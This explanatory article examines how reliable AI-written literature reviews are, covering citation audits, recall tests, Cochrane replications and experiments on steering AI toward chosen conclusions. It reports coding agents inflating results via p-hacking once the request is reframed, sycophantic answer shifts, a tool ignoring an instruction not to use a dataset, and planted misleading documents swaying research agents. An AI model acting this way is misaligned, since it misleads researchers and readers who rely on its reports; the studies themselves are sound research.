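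Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania checked the links given by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links were dead, and between 3% and 13% appeared to be invented. For OpenAI's deep research, 10.1% of links were dead but only 3.5% appeared to be invented. Most of its dead links had once worked, so it had probably relied on an outdated search index. Google's deep research, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 18.5% dead links and 13.3% apparently invented ones. It also gave the most links, 113 per question, so a long list of sources doesn't show that a report is careful.

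Rao and colleagues' claim that their rates of invention are lower bounds is doubtful, because the archive doesn't contain every page, and a real page that disappeared without a copy would count as invented. Jeong's first check had a similar but larger error. It counted temporary failures to reach a database as missing records, which inflated the number of invented references more than tenfold.

They also examined 168,021 links from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 4–9% were dead. However, they took these links from the search tools' output, so many may never have appeared in an answer. Amani and colleagues checked links that newer chatbots had cited and classed only 1–2% as invented.

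Invented links are fairly easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links in their answers fell below 1%, though the tool could not classify another 10–20%. A working link can still lead to an unreliable page. About 18% of the links from GPT-5.1's searches were to Reddit, where an accurate citation may point to an anonymous comment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

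### Comparing agents with human authors

In the audits of medical articles, 8.0% of quotations contained a major error. The table lists this rate alongside results from the AI audits, which define failure in different ways.

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Major quotation error | 8.0% | Authors of medical articles |
| Jeong | Real paper gives no support, even partial | 10.6% or 15.9%, depending on the judge | Three open models from 2026 |
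| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Cited source does not support the statement | 21–50% | Five research products in August 2025 |
| Onweller and colleagues | Fact contradicted, absent or uncertain | 23–61% | Eleven closed models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |

Jeong's definition is the closest to a major error, and it gives a rate up to twice the human rate. But the agents were answering unsolved questions, while the medical authors were mostly writing introductions and discussions in their own field. Another difference is that people judged the medical quotations. The other two audits are not comparable with the 8.0% because they would fail some citations that a human auditor would count as minor errors or as correct.

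The rates for unsupported statements have no human counterpart, because auditors of medical articles check only sentences that have a reference. Agents probably misreport their sources more often than medical authors do, but nobody has had the same raters apply the same rules to both.

As of October 2026, AI companies have released successors to most of the systems in these audits. The results that come closest to describing the systems people use now are those from Jeong, Onweller and colleagues, and Amani and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4. The DeepTRACE scores and most of the dead-link rates describe products from 2025 or earlier and are better treated as historical.

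## Comparing AI reviews with a known body of literature

An AI-written report's references don't show which relevant studies it left out, so auditors need an independent list of those studies. With that list, they can calculate the search's recall (the share of relevant studies it found) and precision (the share of the studies it found that are relevant). Suppose 50 studies of a drug are relevant, and an agent returns 25 studies, 20 of them relevant. Its recall is 40% (20/50) and its precision is 80% (20/25). If it returned 500 studies that included all 50, its recall would be 100% and its precision 10%. A reader can estimate precision without the list by checking whether each study belongs in the report.

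### A search for 102 articles

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. For a review published in 2025, the meteorologist David Schultz and his colleagues searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for the exact phrase "Spanish plume". They found 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Four were specifically about the plume, 14 used it as an integral part of their argument, and 84 mentioned it only in passing.

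In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find the articles without giving them the list. Three were the research modes of chatbots. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser. The searches took place in July and August 2026.

| Tool | Model | Articles found | Recall |
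|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 41% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 39% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 16% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 15% |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 7% |

Together the tools found 57 of the 102 articles on the list. Every article that Codex, ChatGPT and the two Claude tools counted in their reports was on the list, so their precision was perfect. A reader checking those articles would have found nothing wrong. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

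These recall figures make the tools look worse than they would in ordinary use, because a review of the Spanish plume doesn't need to cite 84 passing mentions. The 18 substantial articles are a fairer test. The tools found between 4 and 12 of them, so even the best tool missed a third.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then ran the two coding agents again, with and without a login to a university library. Codex found 42 articles without the login and 82 with it, while Claude Code went from 15 to 79. They conclude that access limited the tools more than ability did. This is mostly convincing, but the login also got the agents past websites that had blocked them as robots, so the test can't separate the effect of subscriptions from the effect of blocking. Access also doesn't explain everything, since with the same login Codex found 72% of the articles published before 2000 and Claude Code found only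 39%.

Each tool ran once, on one topic, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. According to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, several studies have found that the same model can return different studies when asked the same question at different times.

### What the tools did with every article in hand

To test how well AI tools read articles separately from how well they find them, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. They first asked each tool to sort the articles into substantial ones and passing mentions. All three tools identified all 18 substantial articles, a recall of 100%. But Claude Code also classed 34 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Codex 66. Precision was therefore only 35% for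 Claude Code (18/52) and about 21% for the other two. A review based on such a sorting would make the topic seem much better studied than it is.

Each tool then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, such as where the air in the plume comes from. Al Kalbani and colleagues removed the tools' names and made the citation style uniform. Two co-authors, Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, scored the texts without knowing which tool had written each one. Anderson-Frey is an expert on severe storms who had not worked on the 2025 review. They rated every theme from 1 to 5 on writing, depth, accuracy, insight and usefulness. The table shows their average scores for accuracy and insight.

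| Tool | Accuracy (Schultz) | Accuracy (Anderson-Frey) | Insight (Schultz) | Insight (Anderson-Frey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues summarise this as accurate text with little insight. That fits Anderson-Frey's scores, but Schultz gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight, nearly as high as its accuracy score. The two experts gave the same score 24% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if both had picked scores at random. The prompt may also have limited insight, since it penalised unsupported statements and contained no request for interpretation.

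The experts did agree that all three tools, when asked where the literature had reached consensus, answered with more confidence than the articles justify. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt had told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. The tools had been given every article, so missing studies can't be the cause. They weighed the evidence badly, and a reader would think the field had settled questions that researchers still debate.

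One synthesis also wrongly described the plume as a warm, moist layer. The 1968 article that first described the mechanism defined the plume as warm, *dry* air above a moist layer, but later authors applied the name to the wrong air. All three syntheses cited the 1968 article, including the one that contradicted it. It took an expert to notice the error, because several of the articles make the same mistake and a checker who opened one of them would pass the sentence.

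A reference list can also have high recall simply because it is long. Claude Code's synthesis cited all 18 substantial articles, but it cited 79 articles in total, and a random 79 would have included about 14 of the 18. Codex cited only 27 articles, including 13 of the 18, while a random 27 would have included about five. Codex was therefore more selective, but it left out five articles that a review should probably have used.

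### Good marks for reviews with gaps

Experts who grade a review without a list of the papers it should cover may hardly penalise it for omissions. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby, 2026) tested how the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affects literature reviews written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote two reviews for each of ten questions on AI in education, one using a long window and the other using a short window over three rounds. For each question, the software fetched the top 100 papers from Semantic Scholar and the top 50 from arXiv.

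Two specialists in the field graded ten reviews each on 15 criteria, for a maximum of 75 points. Every review scored between 52 and 61. The two that scored 61 counted as "excellent" and the rest as "good". Window length made almost no difference to the totals, which averaged 56.9 for long windows and 55.4 for short ones.

Some of the reviews nevertheless left out essential work. One, on ethics and algorithmic bias in education, scored 57 and cited nothing by Wayne Holmes or Ryan Baker, whose work the graders considered critical to the subject. None of the 15 criteria covers whether a review includes the important studies, so the graders had no criterion for marking down the omission. One criterion gives full marks when most references are from the last five years, which could reward a review for missing older work.

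Like Bishop with the autism scans, the graders noticed the gap because they knew the field, so they may have missed others. Chaudhry and colleagues write in their abstract that longer windows make such omissions worse, but their findings section reports omissions regardless of window size, and the scores can't settle whether window size matters. The software may also not have fetched any papers by the two missing authors. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so the reviews are limited evidence about current models, but the grading problem doesn't depend on the model. One of the three authors works for ResearchPal, which sells a tool for writing literature reviews.

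### Vague sentences and missing papers

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, compared six versions of a review on how food systems become more sustainable, a subject they know well. They assembled 280 papers, partly with AI. Claude then picked the 31 it rated most relevant, and two of the researchers agreed on their own 31. Claude wrote one review from each set, using the same prompt.

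The review based on Claude's selection of papers was mainstream and politically neutral. The one based on the researchers' selection was critical, with much more about power and colonial history. Nobody had asked for either slant. The first review said that future research should explore power and the experience of poorer countries, but the second showed that a good deal of this research already existed. To a reader of the first review, its omissions therefore looked like gaps in the literature.

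Both reviews contained sentences that sounded informative but reported no finding. An example is the claim that a 2018 paper "identifies how learning and innovation networks across Europe frame adaptation strategies". This gives the paper's topic but not its findings, and a writer could produce it from the title or abstract. It is also almost impossible to refute, so it would probably pass a citation check.

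In another passage, Claude wrote that "multiple studies" show farmers' markets and similar schemes to be economically marginal. Despite the plural, it then cited only one study, which is about nature conservation on Dutch farms and provides no evidence about farmers' markets. Claude correctly reported that conservation provided less than 10% of income for 81% of the participating farms. But it used these figures to question whether markets can make farming sustainable, whereas in the study they support the argument that subsidies had been essential.

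The second review also left out 11 of the 31 papers that Claude had been told to use. Adding them back took one researcher eight hours. Lahlou and colleagues suspect that the model had too much text to process. The 1,500-word limit probably contributed, since it left fewer than 50 words for each paper, and it may also explain some of the vagueness.

They also ran a small test of recall. The first author knew of a relevant theory outside the mainstream and didn't mention it to his colleagues, to see whether the search would find it. It never did, and because people and AI both took part in the search, the failure belongs to both.

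Claude's selection and the researchers' had only six papers in common, which Lahlou and colleagues take as an indirect sign that the model prefers mainstream work. The overlap is small, since two random selections of 31 papers from 280 would share three or four on average. But the two researchers also didn't agree well with each other before they discussed their choices (a kappa of 0.31). The low overlap therefore shows that the model's judgements differed from the researchers', but not that they were worse.

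### Recent, accessible and well-known papers

The five searches for the Spanish plume found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Al Kalbani and colleagues compare this with Poe and Dryer's observation in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that AI-written reviews cite very recent papers and a few classics, with little in between.

The tools seem to have missed older articles more because of limited access than because of a preference for recent work. The journal *Weather* published 35 of the 102 articles, and its publisher offers many of those from before about 2005 only as scanned images, which software can't search for a phrase. The tools found 2 of the 11 articles from those years in *Weather*, compared with 7 of 11 in other journals. When the tools had all the PDFs, they did not share a preference for recent work. The median publication year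 was 2015 for the collection, 2012 for the articles Codex cited and 2017 for those Claude Code cited.

An AI agent may be unable to access an article that people can read for free. The American Meteorological Society (AMS) makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests, so without the login Claude Code found none of the 11 AMS articles on the list. Codex, which the site did not block, found eight.

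The evidence on well-known papers is weaker and mixed. The reference lists that Zhao and colleagues examined suggest that AI tools favour prominent authors. But the two authors missing from the review in Chaudhry and colleagues' study were highly cited.

Any of these tendencies can skew a summary even if the agent has no view on the subject. Without the library login, Codex found 59% of the articles published since 2020 and 28% of those from before 2000. Suppose a literature contains 30 recent studies that support a treatment and 30 old ones that don't. An agent with the same success rates would find about 18 of the supportive studies and 8 of the others, so an evenly divided literature would appear to favour the treatment by about two to one.

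A preference for highly cited papers would skew a review in a more predictable direction, because papers with positive results tend to be cited more. An agent that opened the most cited papers first would probably read too many papers with positive results. If people then copied its references into their own papers, the citation gap between positive and other results would widen.

### Repeating Cochrane's reviews

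Systematic reviews in medicine allow a stricter test than the Spanish plume example, because each has a set of included studies and a numerical result. They can also reach verdicts about treatments, which missing articles could reverse. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) introduced otto-SR, a system that screens studies and extracts their data. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a librarian's page at the University of British Columbia, otto-SR used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both models from early 2025.

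The later abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports on 32,357 records from five published reviews. The otto-SR system kept 96.7% of the studies that the original reviewers had included, while graduate-level human researchers kept 81.7%. This measure is called recall, though medical researchers usually call it sensitivity. The system rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant records, and the human researchers rejected 98.1%.

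Even with numbers this high, a good deal of work would remain. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. otto-SR would keep 97 of the relevant records and about 208 of the 9,900 irrelevant ones, for a precision of only 32%. The human researchers would have a precision of about 30% and would miss 18 relevant studies instead of three. Missed studies matter more for a review, because someone can still remove the irrelevant ones later.

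otto-SR extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data items correctly, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers. It still got roughly 310 items wrong, any of which could be the main result of a trial.

Cao and his colleagues then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After people had checked the output, the results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Three changes in 12 is a lot for reviews with Cochrane's reputation. But because otto-SR also updated the reviews, some of the 50 extra studies may have been published after the original searches rather than missed by them. A tiny change in the numbers can also make a result gain or lose significance, so the practical advice may have stayed the same.

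Cao's first abstract described a system that covered everything "from initial search to analysis". The later one describes a system that performs three tasks (screening, extraction and judging the risk of bias) and reports that two people reviewed every discrepancy. The changed results therefore came from software and people together. A conference abstract by Cao from May 2026 still claims "superhuman performance".

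Nature's *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (2025) reported that sceptics urged caution. One difficulty is that outsiders couldn't try the system, otto-SR. The librarian who wrote UBC Wiki's page had talked to the developers but could not assess it without access, and the page lists it as still unreleased in 2026. In Nature's *Why AI can’t be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief objects more broadly that nobody can examine whether a closed tool includes more trials that favour one drug company. The column adds that Cochrane's reviews have so far taken longer with AI tools than by hand. Cochrane also has an interest here, since its reputation rests on reviews by people, but anyone with access to a tool could check both complaints.

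Selecting the correct studies is also harder when other studies closely resemble them. *The 52.7% Problem* (2026), a blog post, describes MetaSyn, a benchmark built from 442 reviews in Nature Portfolio journals. MetaSyn mixes the correct studies with others that seem eligible but break one of the review's rules. The search step could retrieve up to 90.9% of the correct studies, but the post calls AI systems "alarmingly unreliable" at picking them out.

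### What the RAISE guidance asks

RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) is an initiative that Cochrane co-leads, with guidance in three papers. Cochrane and three similar organisations (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) set out their joint position in November 2025. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) states as its first key message that the people who produce a review remain responsible for it, including for the decision to use AI. UBC Wiki's notes on RAISE list three further requirements: a person must oversee the work, AI must not make the methods less rigorous, and authors must report all use of AI.

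Flemyng told The New Republic that reviewers also need to validate a tool in the specific review before relying on it. Farhad Shokraneh, who studies systematic reviews at Oxford and Bristol, objected that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it".

Checking a sample of the records that a screening tool rejected is a weak way to validate it. If a tool rejects 5,000 records and a reviewer finds nothing relevant in a sample of 300, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of the rejected records, or 50 studies, could still be relevant. For a review that includes 40 studies, recall could then be as low as 44% (40/90). Testing the tool on studies already known to be relevant is more efficient. If it accepts 60 out of 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of studies like them. However, the studies that a reviewer already knows may be easier for the tool to recognise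 than the rest.

Cochrane is also testing tools centrally against set accuracy thresholds. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, RTI International's slides on the programme, discloses that since 2024 RTI has held shares in Nested Knowledge, which makes such a tool. Separately, Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’* reports that a Cochrane journal invited Nested Knowledge's developers to describe their software, published the paper, then retracted it over conflicts of interest. The developers had declared their shares in the company.

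### When the list itself is wrong

Recall and precision are only as reliable as the list of studies they are measured against. If Cochrane's original 64 studies had been the standard for otto-SR, the 50 extra studies it found would have counted as errors, and its precision would have been at most 56% (64/114). Once people had confirmed that the extra studies were eligible, all 50 counted as correct.

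Gaps in published reviews are a familiar problem. GRADE Working Group's *Is Your "Gold Standard" Truly Gold?* (2026) describes a review in which Lesley Uttley and her team examined 485 articles about the faults of systematic reviews. They found 67 kinds of problem and sorted them into four groups, one of which concerns whether a review includes all the relevant evidence. If human screeners miss 18% of eligible studies, as they did in the comparison with otto-SR, the lists they compile for benchmarks will also have gaps.

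Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many relevant studies are missing. Suppose a person finds 64 relevant studies and an agent finds 80, and 56 appear in both lists. The agent found 56 of the person's 64, or 87.5%. If it finds the same share of all relevant studies, there are about 91 of them (80/0.875). The two lists contain 88 between them, so about three are missing from both. This works only if the two searches miss studies independently. If neither can reach studies behind the same paywall, the estimate will be too low.

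A slanted list is harder to deal with than an incomplete one. If an agent were tested against the literature that Philip Morris planned to supply for Sullivan's review, it would get perfect recall by reproducing the company's choice of studies and lose precision for every study it added that was unfavorable to the company. Before using a published review as a benchmark, a tester can check it for the signs of slant that AMSTAR 2 covers, such as a missing protocol or an unexplained exclusion.

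The AI tools being tested may also have access to the list they are compared against. Al Kalbani and colleagues included NotebookLM in their search for Spanish plume articles, but had to discard its result because it had used the public dataset behind the 2025 review, despite an instruction not to. They can't rule out that the other models were trained on the review. An unpublished list avoids this problem, but outsiders can't check its quality.

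## Experiments that push AI toward a chosen conclusion

An AI system can also slant a review toward the answer its user wants, by selecting, weighing or wording the evidence to fit, as a human reviewer might. Philip Morris needed a budget, a consultant and a round of comments to get the conclusion it preferred about sudden infant death, while a user of an AI system needs only a sentence or two and can try again within minutes if the first report disappoints.

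A leading question can push an AI toward a chosen conclusion. For example, "Why does this pill improve sleep?" assumes that the pill improves sleep. An explicit instruction to argue one side can have the same effect. Someone can also put misleading material among the sources, so that the system reaches the chosen conclusion without being instructed to.

### Leading questions

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to move its answer toward what the user seems to believe. Developers train chatbots to give answers that human raters prefer, and researchers often blame this training for sycophancy because raters may prefer agreement to accuracy.

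Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how a user's opinion affects models' accuracy on about 42,000 factual questions with short, checkable answers. They gave each question to 14 openly available models in three forms: alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. They worded the opinions in 21 ways. Every model scored highest with correct opinions and lowest with incorrect ones. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often.

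Confident opinions swayed the models more than hesitant ones. Whether users claimed or disclaimed expertise changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. The largest effect came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. Some of that drop may not be sycophancy, because the user has just told the model what "we" think, so X is arguably the right answer to the question as worded. A version that began the same way but asked what *you* think can't have cut accuracy by more than 16 points, because that was the second-largest drop for any wording.

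These models answered trivia and science questions from memory, so they had no studies to select or weigh. The closest evidence on research summaries is more limited. University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, a web page about a lab's work on overstated findings, reports that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes and beliefs, but it doesn't give the size of the shift.

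A research agent could be more vulnerable than a chatbot because it turns the user's question into search queries. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that a query based on a hypothesis often resembles the abstracts of supportive studies more than those of null studies, which may use different language. An agent asked why the pill improves sleep might search for "pill improves sleep" and find the four favourable trials first.

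The order of the list affects which studies the agent reads. In one experiment in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, two models searched for evidence on 200 medical questions, with about 16 candidate studies per question and four rounds of searching. The experimenters ranked the same studies with the supporting ones first in some runs and the opposing ones first in others. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. The average score of the studies the models opened differed by 0.24 between the two orders, about an eighth of the scale.

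That experiment changed the ranking but not the user's wording. No published experiment seems to have given a research agent the same question in neutral and slanted forms and compared the studies the agent cited. Audits have found many one-sided answers to leading questions, but without a neutral version of each question, it is hard to tell how many of those answers were one-sided because of the wording.

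### Asking for a significant result

Experiments on direct instructions mostly concern data analysis, not literature reviews. They test for *p-hacking*, trying one analysis after another until one gives a statistically significant result and reporting only that analysis.

In February 2026, Asher and colleagues tested whether two coding agents would steer an analysis toward a chosen conclusion on request. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the team used data from four published political science studies with null or nearly null results and increased the pressure in steps. Both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and refused a direct request for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented searching for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many versions of the analysis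 and inflated the results. They inflated them more when the study's design left more choices open.

The refusals are therefore weak reassurance. The agents refused when the user named the misconduct, but few people who want a slanted analysis would call it misconduct, even to themselves.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines the choices agents make in their own code. The agents compared how employment changed in different groups, and had to choose among four measures of employment and decide whether to allow for fixed differences between business chains. They chose a given option 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most statistically significant result, although the pattern varied by model and context.

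Four measures and two ways of treating chains make eight versions of the analysis. If there is no real effect and each version has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The real figure would be lower because all eight versions use the same data, but an agent that picks the most significant result will still report false effects more than 5% of the time.

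Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound. The agents could still have chosen selectively, since each of the eight versions may be defensible by itself, like each statement in the four-trial summary of the sleeping pill. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's skill in choosing methods from resistance to pressure, and argues that reliable analysis needs both. Better models may choose methods more skillfully without becoming more resistant to pressure.

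A user may be able to push AI toward a result without asking for it, by choosing the AI's persona. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. The results varied much as those of independent human teams do, and changing the persona assigned to the analysts shifted the results.

### Changes of fact and changes of tone

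Balani and Panda asked a language model to interpret four statistical summaries. One showed a genuine effect. In another, which they call confounded, a different variable explained the apparent effect. The other two were null results, one from a study large enough to be informative and one from a study too small to settle the question.

They paired each summary with four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for complete honesty, one told the model to search hard for positive signs, and one told it to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses. None asked for a false statement. They ran each combination 30 times, for 480 responses, and an LLM judge compared every response with the correct interpretation. In the table, the first number is the share of responses with a wrong conclusion, and the second is the share with a slanted tone.

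| Data | Neutral | Honest | Look for positive signs | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 3% / 47% | 97% / 100% |
| Confounded | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 83% |
| Null, large study | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 100% |
| Null, small study | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 100% / 97% | 70% / 100% |

With the critical prompt, the model reached the wrong conclusion about the genuine effect in 29 of 30 runs. It left the numbers unchanged but found reasons to distrust them, such as the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the effects.

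When the prompt asked for positive signs in the small null study, the model was wrong all 30 times, but mostly in the opposite direction to the one the user wanted. It usually called the result a credible null, although the study was too small to show whether an effect existed. The judge flagged only 5 of the 480 responses as too positive. The model therefore rarely gave false good news to users who wanted it, but it almost always helped users who wanted to dismiss a sound result.

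That difference matters for commissioned work, because a sponsor often only needs to raise doubt. Sullivan's final review called the evidence "less well established", without claiming that smoke was safe for babies.

In Balani and Panda's table, two of the 16 combinations account for about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions (59 of 88), although they write that these two account for nearly all of them. Another 21 came from the critical prompt with the small null study. They also used only one summary for each kind of data, so thirty runs show how consistently the model treats that summary, but not how it would treat a different genuine effect.

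A model can write a one-sided summary without being dishonest if the user asks for one, as a lawyer might ask for the strongest case for one side. The problem arises when the user presents the result as a balanced assessment and doesn't disclose the prompt.

The changes of tone would be hard for a citation checker to catch, because every statement could match the data while the emphasis misled. For the large null study, the prompt that asked for positive signs changed the tone in 27 of 30 responses but did not change the conclusion in any of them.

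In these experiments, the model or agent started with all the data. An agent writing a literature review also decides what to read, so pressure toward a conclusion could affect its searches as well as its interpretation. Nobody seems to have measured whether it affects the searches.

### Misleading material among the sources

Asking a neutral question won't protect a user if the sources are bad. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such sources. They devised a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, generated believable documents supporting it, and added them to the material the agents could retrieve, without publishing anything on the open web. They tested two open-source research systems, each with three models, and Gemini Deep Research. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just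 mentioned or rebutted it.

None of the reports endorsed the false conclusion without a misleading document, but 54.7% did on average with one. The rate was higher when the document reached the agent late in its work, just before it wrote the report. Adding more documents made little further difference.

The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because an agent would be unlikely to reach an invented conclusion on its own. Some of the conclusions also concerned methods or events that don't exist, so honest writers would have had no reason to deny them. The 54.7% applies only once someone has placed a misleading document within the agent's reach, so it is not an estimate of how often agents are misled in ordinary use.

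The models adopted the conclusions of misleading documents during longer tasks, even though they could identify the documents as misleading when asked about them. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading, and those five included the three that later powered the open-source systems. Similarly, Yun and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always recognised spin but was still swayed by it.

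Zhu and colleagues tried two defences. They told the agent to treat claims as unverified until it had corroborated them, and they had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Both defences reduced failures, but some remained even when the two were combined.

As with spin, checking the citation won't help. A reader has to ask whether any independent source supports the claim.

Sources can also push an AI toward a chosen conclusion without being false. If a user uploads only the four favourable trials of the sleeping pill, a system that summarises them faithfully will write the four-trial summary. The choice of papers also explains why Lahlou and colleagues got two such different reviews from one model.

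### A climate paper with Grok 3 as lead author

In March 2025 the journal *Science of Climate Change* published "A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis". The paper rejects the mainstream view that human emissions are the main cause of recent warming. Its lead author is Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The human co-authors include Willie Soon, a longtime critic of mainstream climate science whose earlier research received money from fossil fuel companies.

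According to an April 2025 AFP report, the paper states that Grok 3 wrote the entire manuscript while the co-authors guided its development. Supporters promoted it as the first peer-reviewed climate research led by AI and presented the AI's role as a sign of neutrality and strict logic. Critics objected that the paper relied on contested papers, including some by Soon. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist known for finding problems in published research, pointed out that the co-authors had supplied their datasets but not their prompts.

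Her objection is the most useful one for a reader because the significance of the paper's conclusion depends on what "guided" means. If the co-authors asked Grok 3 to weigh all the evidence and it reached this conclusion unprompted, that would at least be a surprising fact about Grok 3. If they asked it to make the case against the mainstream view, or supplied the papers they wanted it to use, the paper only argues for one side. Even with an AI as lead author, a paper is not independent of the people who chose the question and the sources.

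### Asking again, neutrally and in reverse

A reader who suspects that a summary is slanted can start by asking for the full conversation, any uploaded files and the search log. The final message alone may not be enough, because the user may have stated the answer they wanted several messages earlier. The prompts will show any leading question or instruction to argue one side, and the files and log may show a narrow choice of sources.

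An author can get around this check by asking a neutral question many times and keeping a report that reaches the conclusion they want. If one run in five reaches that conclusion, the chance of getting it at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The prompt and log for the chosen run would show no sign of this selection.

Asking the question again would expose this, because most new reports would disagree with the published one. For the sleeping pill, a reader could ask "What effect does the pill have on sleep?", then "Why does the pill improve sleep?" and "Why does the pill fail to improve sleep?" If the conclusion changes with the question, the wording is affecting it more than the evidence is. If the conclusion stays the same, the wording probably isn't the cause. Even then, the reports could all be missing the same evidence, for example because a website blocks the agent,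 or they could all have found the same misleading document.

The next step is to compare the reference lists, which may differ even when the conclusions are similar. But some difference is normal even with an identical prompt, as *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) reports for research agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A single pair of reports is therefore weak evidence that a change in the prompt caused the difference.

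Repeating the neutral question gives a baseline for how much the cited studies overlap without a slant. In a hypothetical example, each report cites 20 studies. If two neutral reports have 12 in common, they share 43% of the 28 studies cited in either. If a neutral report and a slanted one have only five in common, they share 14% of 35. The lower overlap suggests that the slant changed which studies were cited only because the two neutral reports overlap much more.

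The direction of the difference matters more than its size. A reader could run each of the two leading questions four times and calculate the share of null trials in each reference list. If the wording made no difference, all 70 ways to divide the eight lists into two groups of four would be equally likely. The chance that every "fail to improve" list would have a higher share of null trials than every "improve" list would then be 1 in 70, or 1.4%. With three runs of each question, the chance would be 1 in 20, and with one run of each, 1 in 2.

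This shows whether the system is easy to push toward a conclusion, but not whether somebody pushed it in a particular report. To check that, the reader has to compare the report's published reference list with the lists from the neutral runs. The comparison should preferably be made soon after publication and with the same model, because a newer model or changes to the web could also explain a difference.

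No published study seems to have tested these checks on literature reviews, for example by giving readers a mixture of neutral and slanted reports and counting how many of the slanted ones they identify. The closest tests use software. *Inference after coding agents* offers a way to detect and correct for selective choices in data analysis. *Search Shapes Conclusions* presents a method for literature searches that cut the gap between supporting-first and opposing-first rankings by 39%. That method needs a complete list of the documents the agent could have opened and a record of how likely it was to choose each one, which ordinary users of commercial products don't get.

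## Experiments on what readers notice

Most readers never repeat an AI's search or compare its reference lists. They judge a summary by cues such as its tone, its references or who paid for it. A cue is useful only if it tends to differ between accurate and inaccurate texts. To find out which cues sway people, experimenters usually write two versions of a text, give each to a random group of readers, and compare the ratings.

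*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, included 35 reports. Only two of them examined the effect of spin on readers.

### Clinicians and patients

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues ran one of those two studies, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They used two versions of each abstract, the original with spin and a rewrite without it. The abstracts reported cancer trials and were the same ones that Yun and colleagues later gave to language models. Half of the 300 clinicians, all of whom had some involvement in research, read an original, and the other half read a rewrite. Those who read an original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

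The clinicians also rated the trials as 0.59 points less rigorous. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong, but they still thought more highly of the treatment.

(The abstract gives the confidence interval for rigour as −1.13 to 0.05, which includes zero and contradicts its p-value of .034. The upper limit should almost certainly be −0.05, but the systematic review copied the misprint.)

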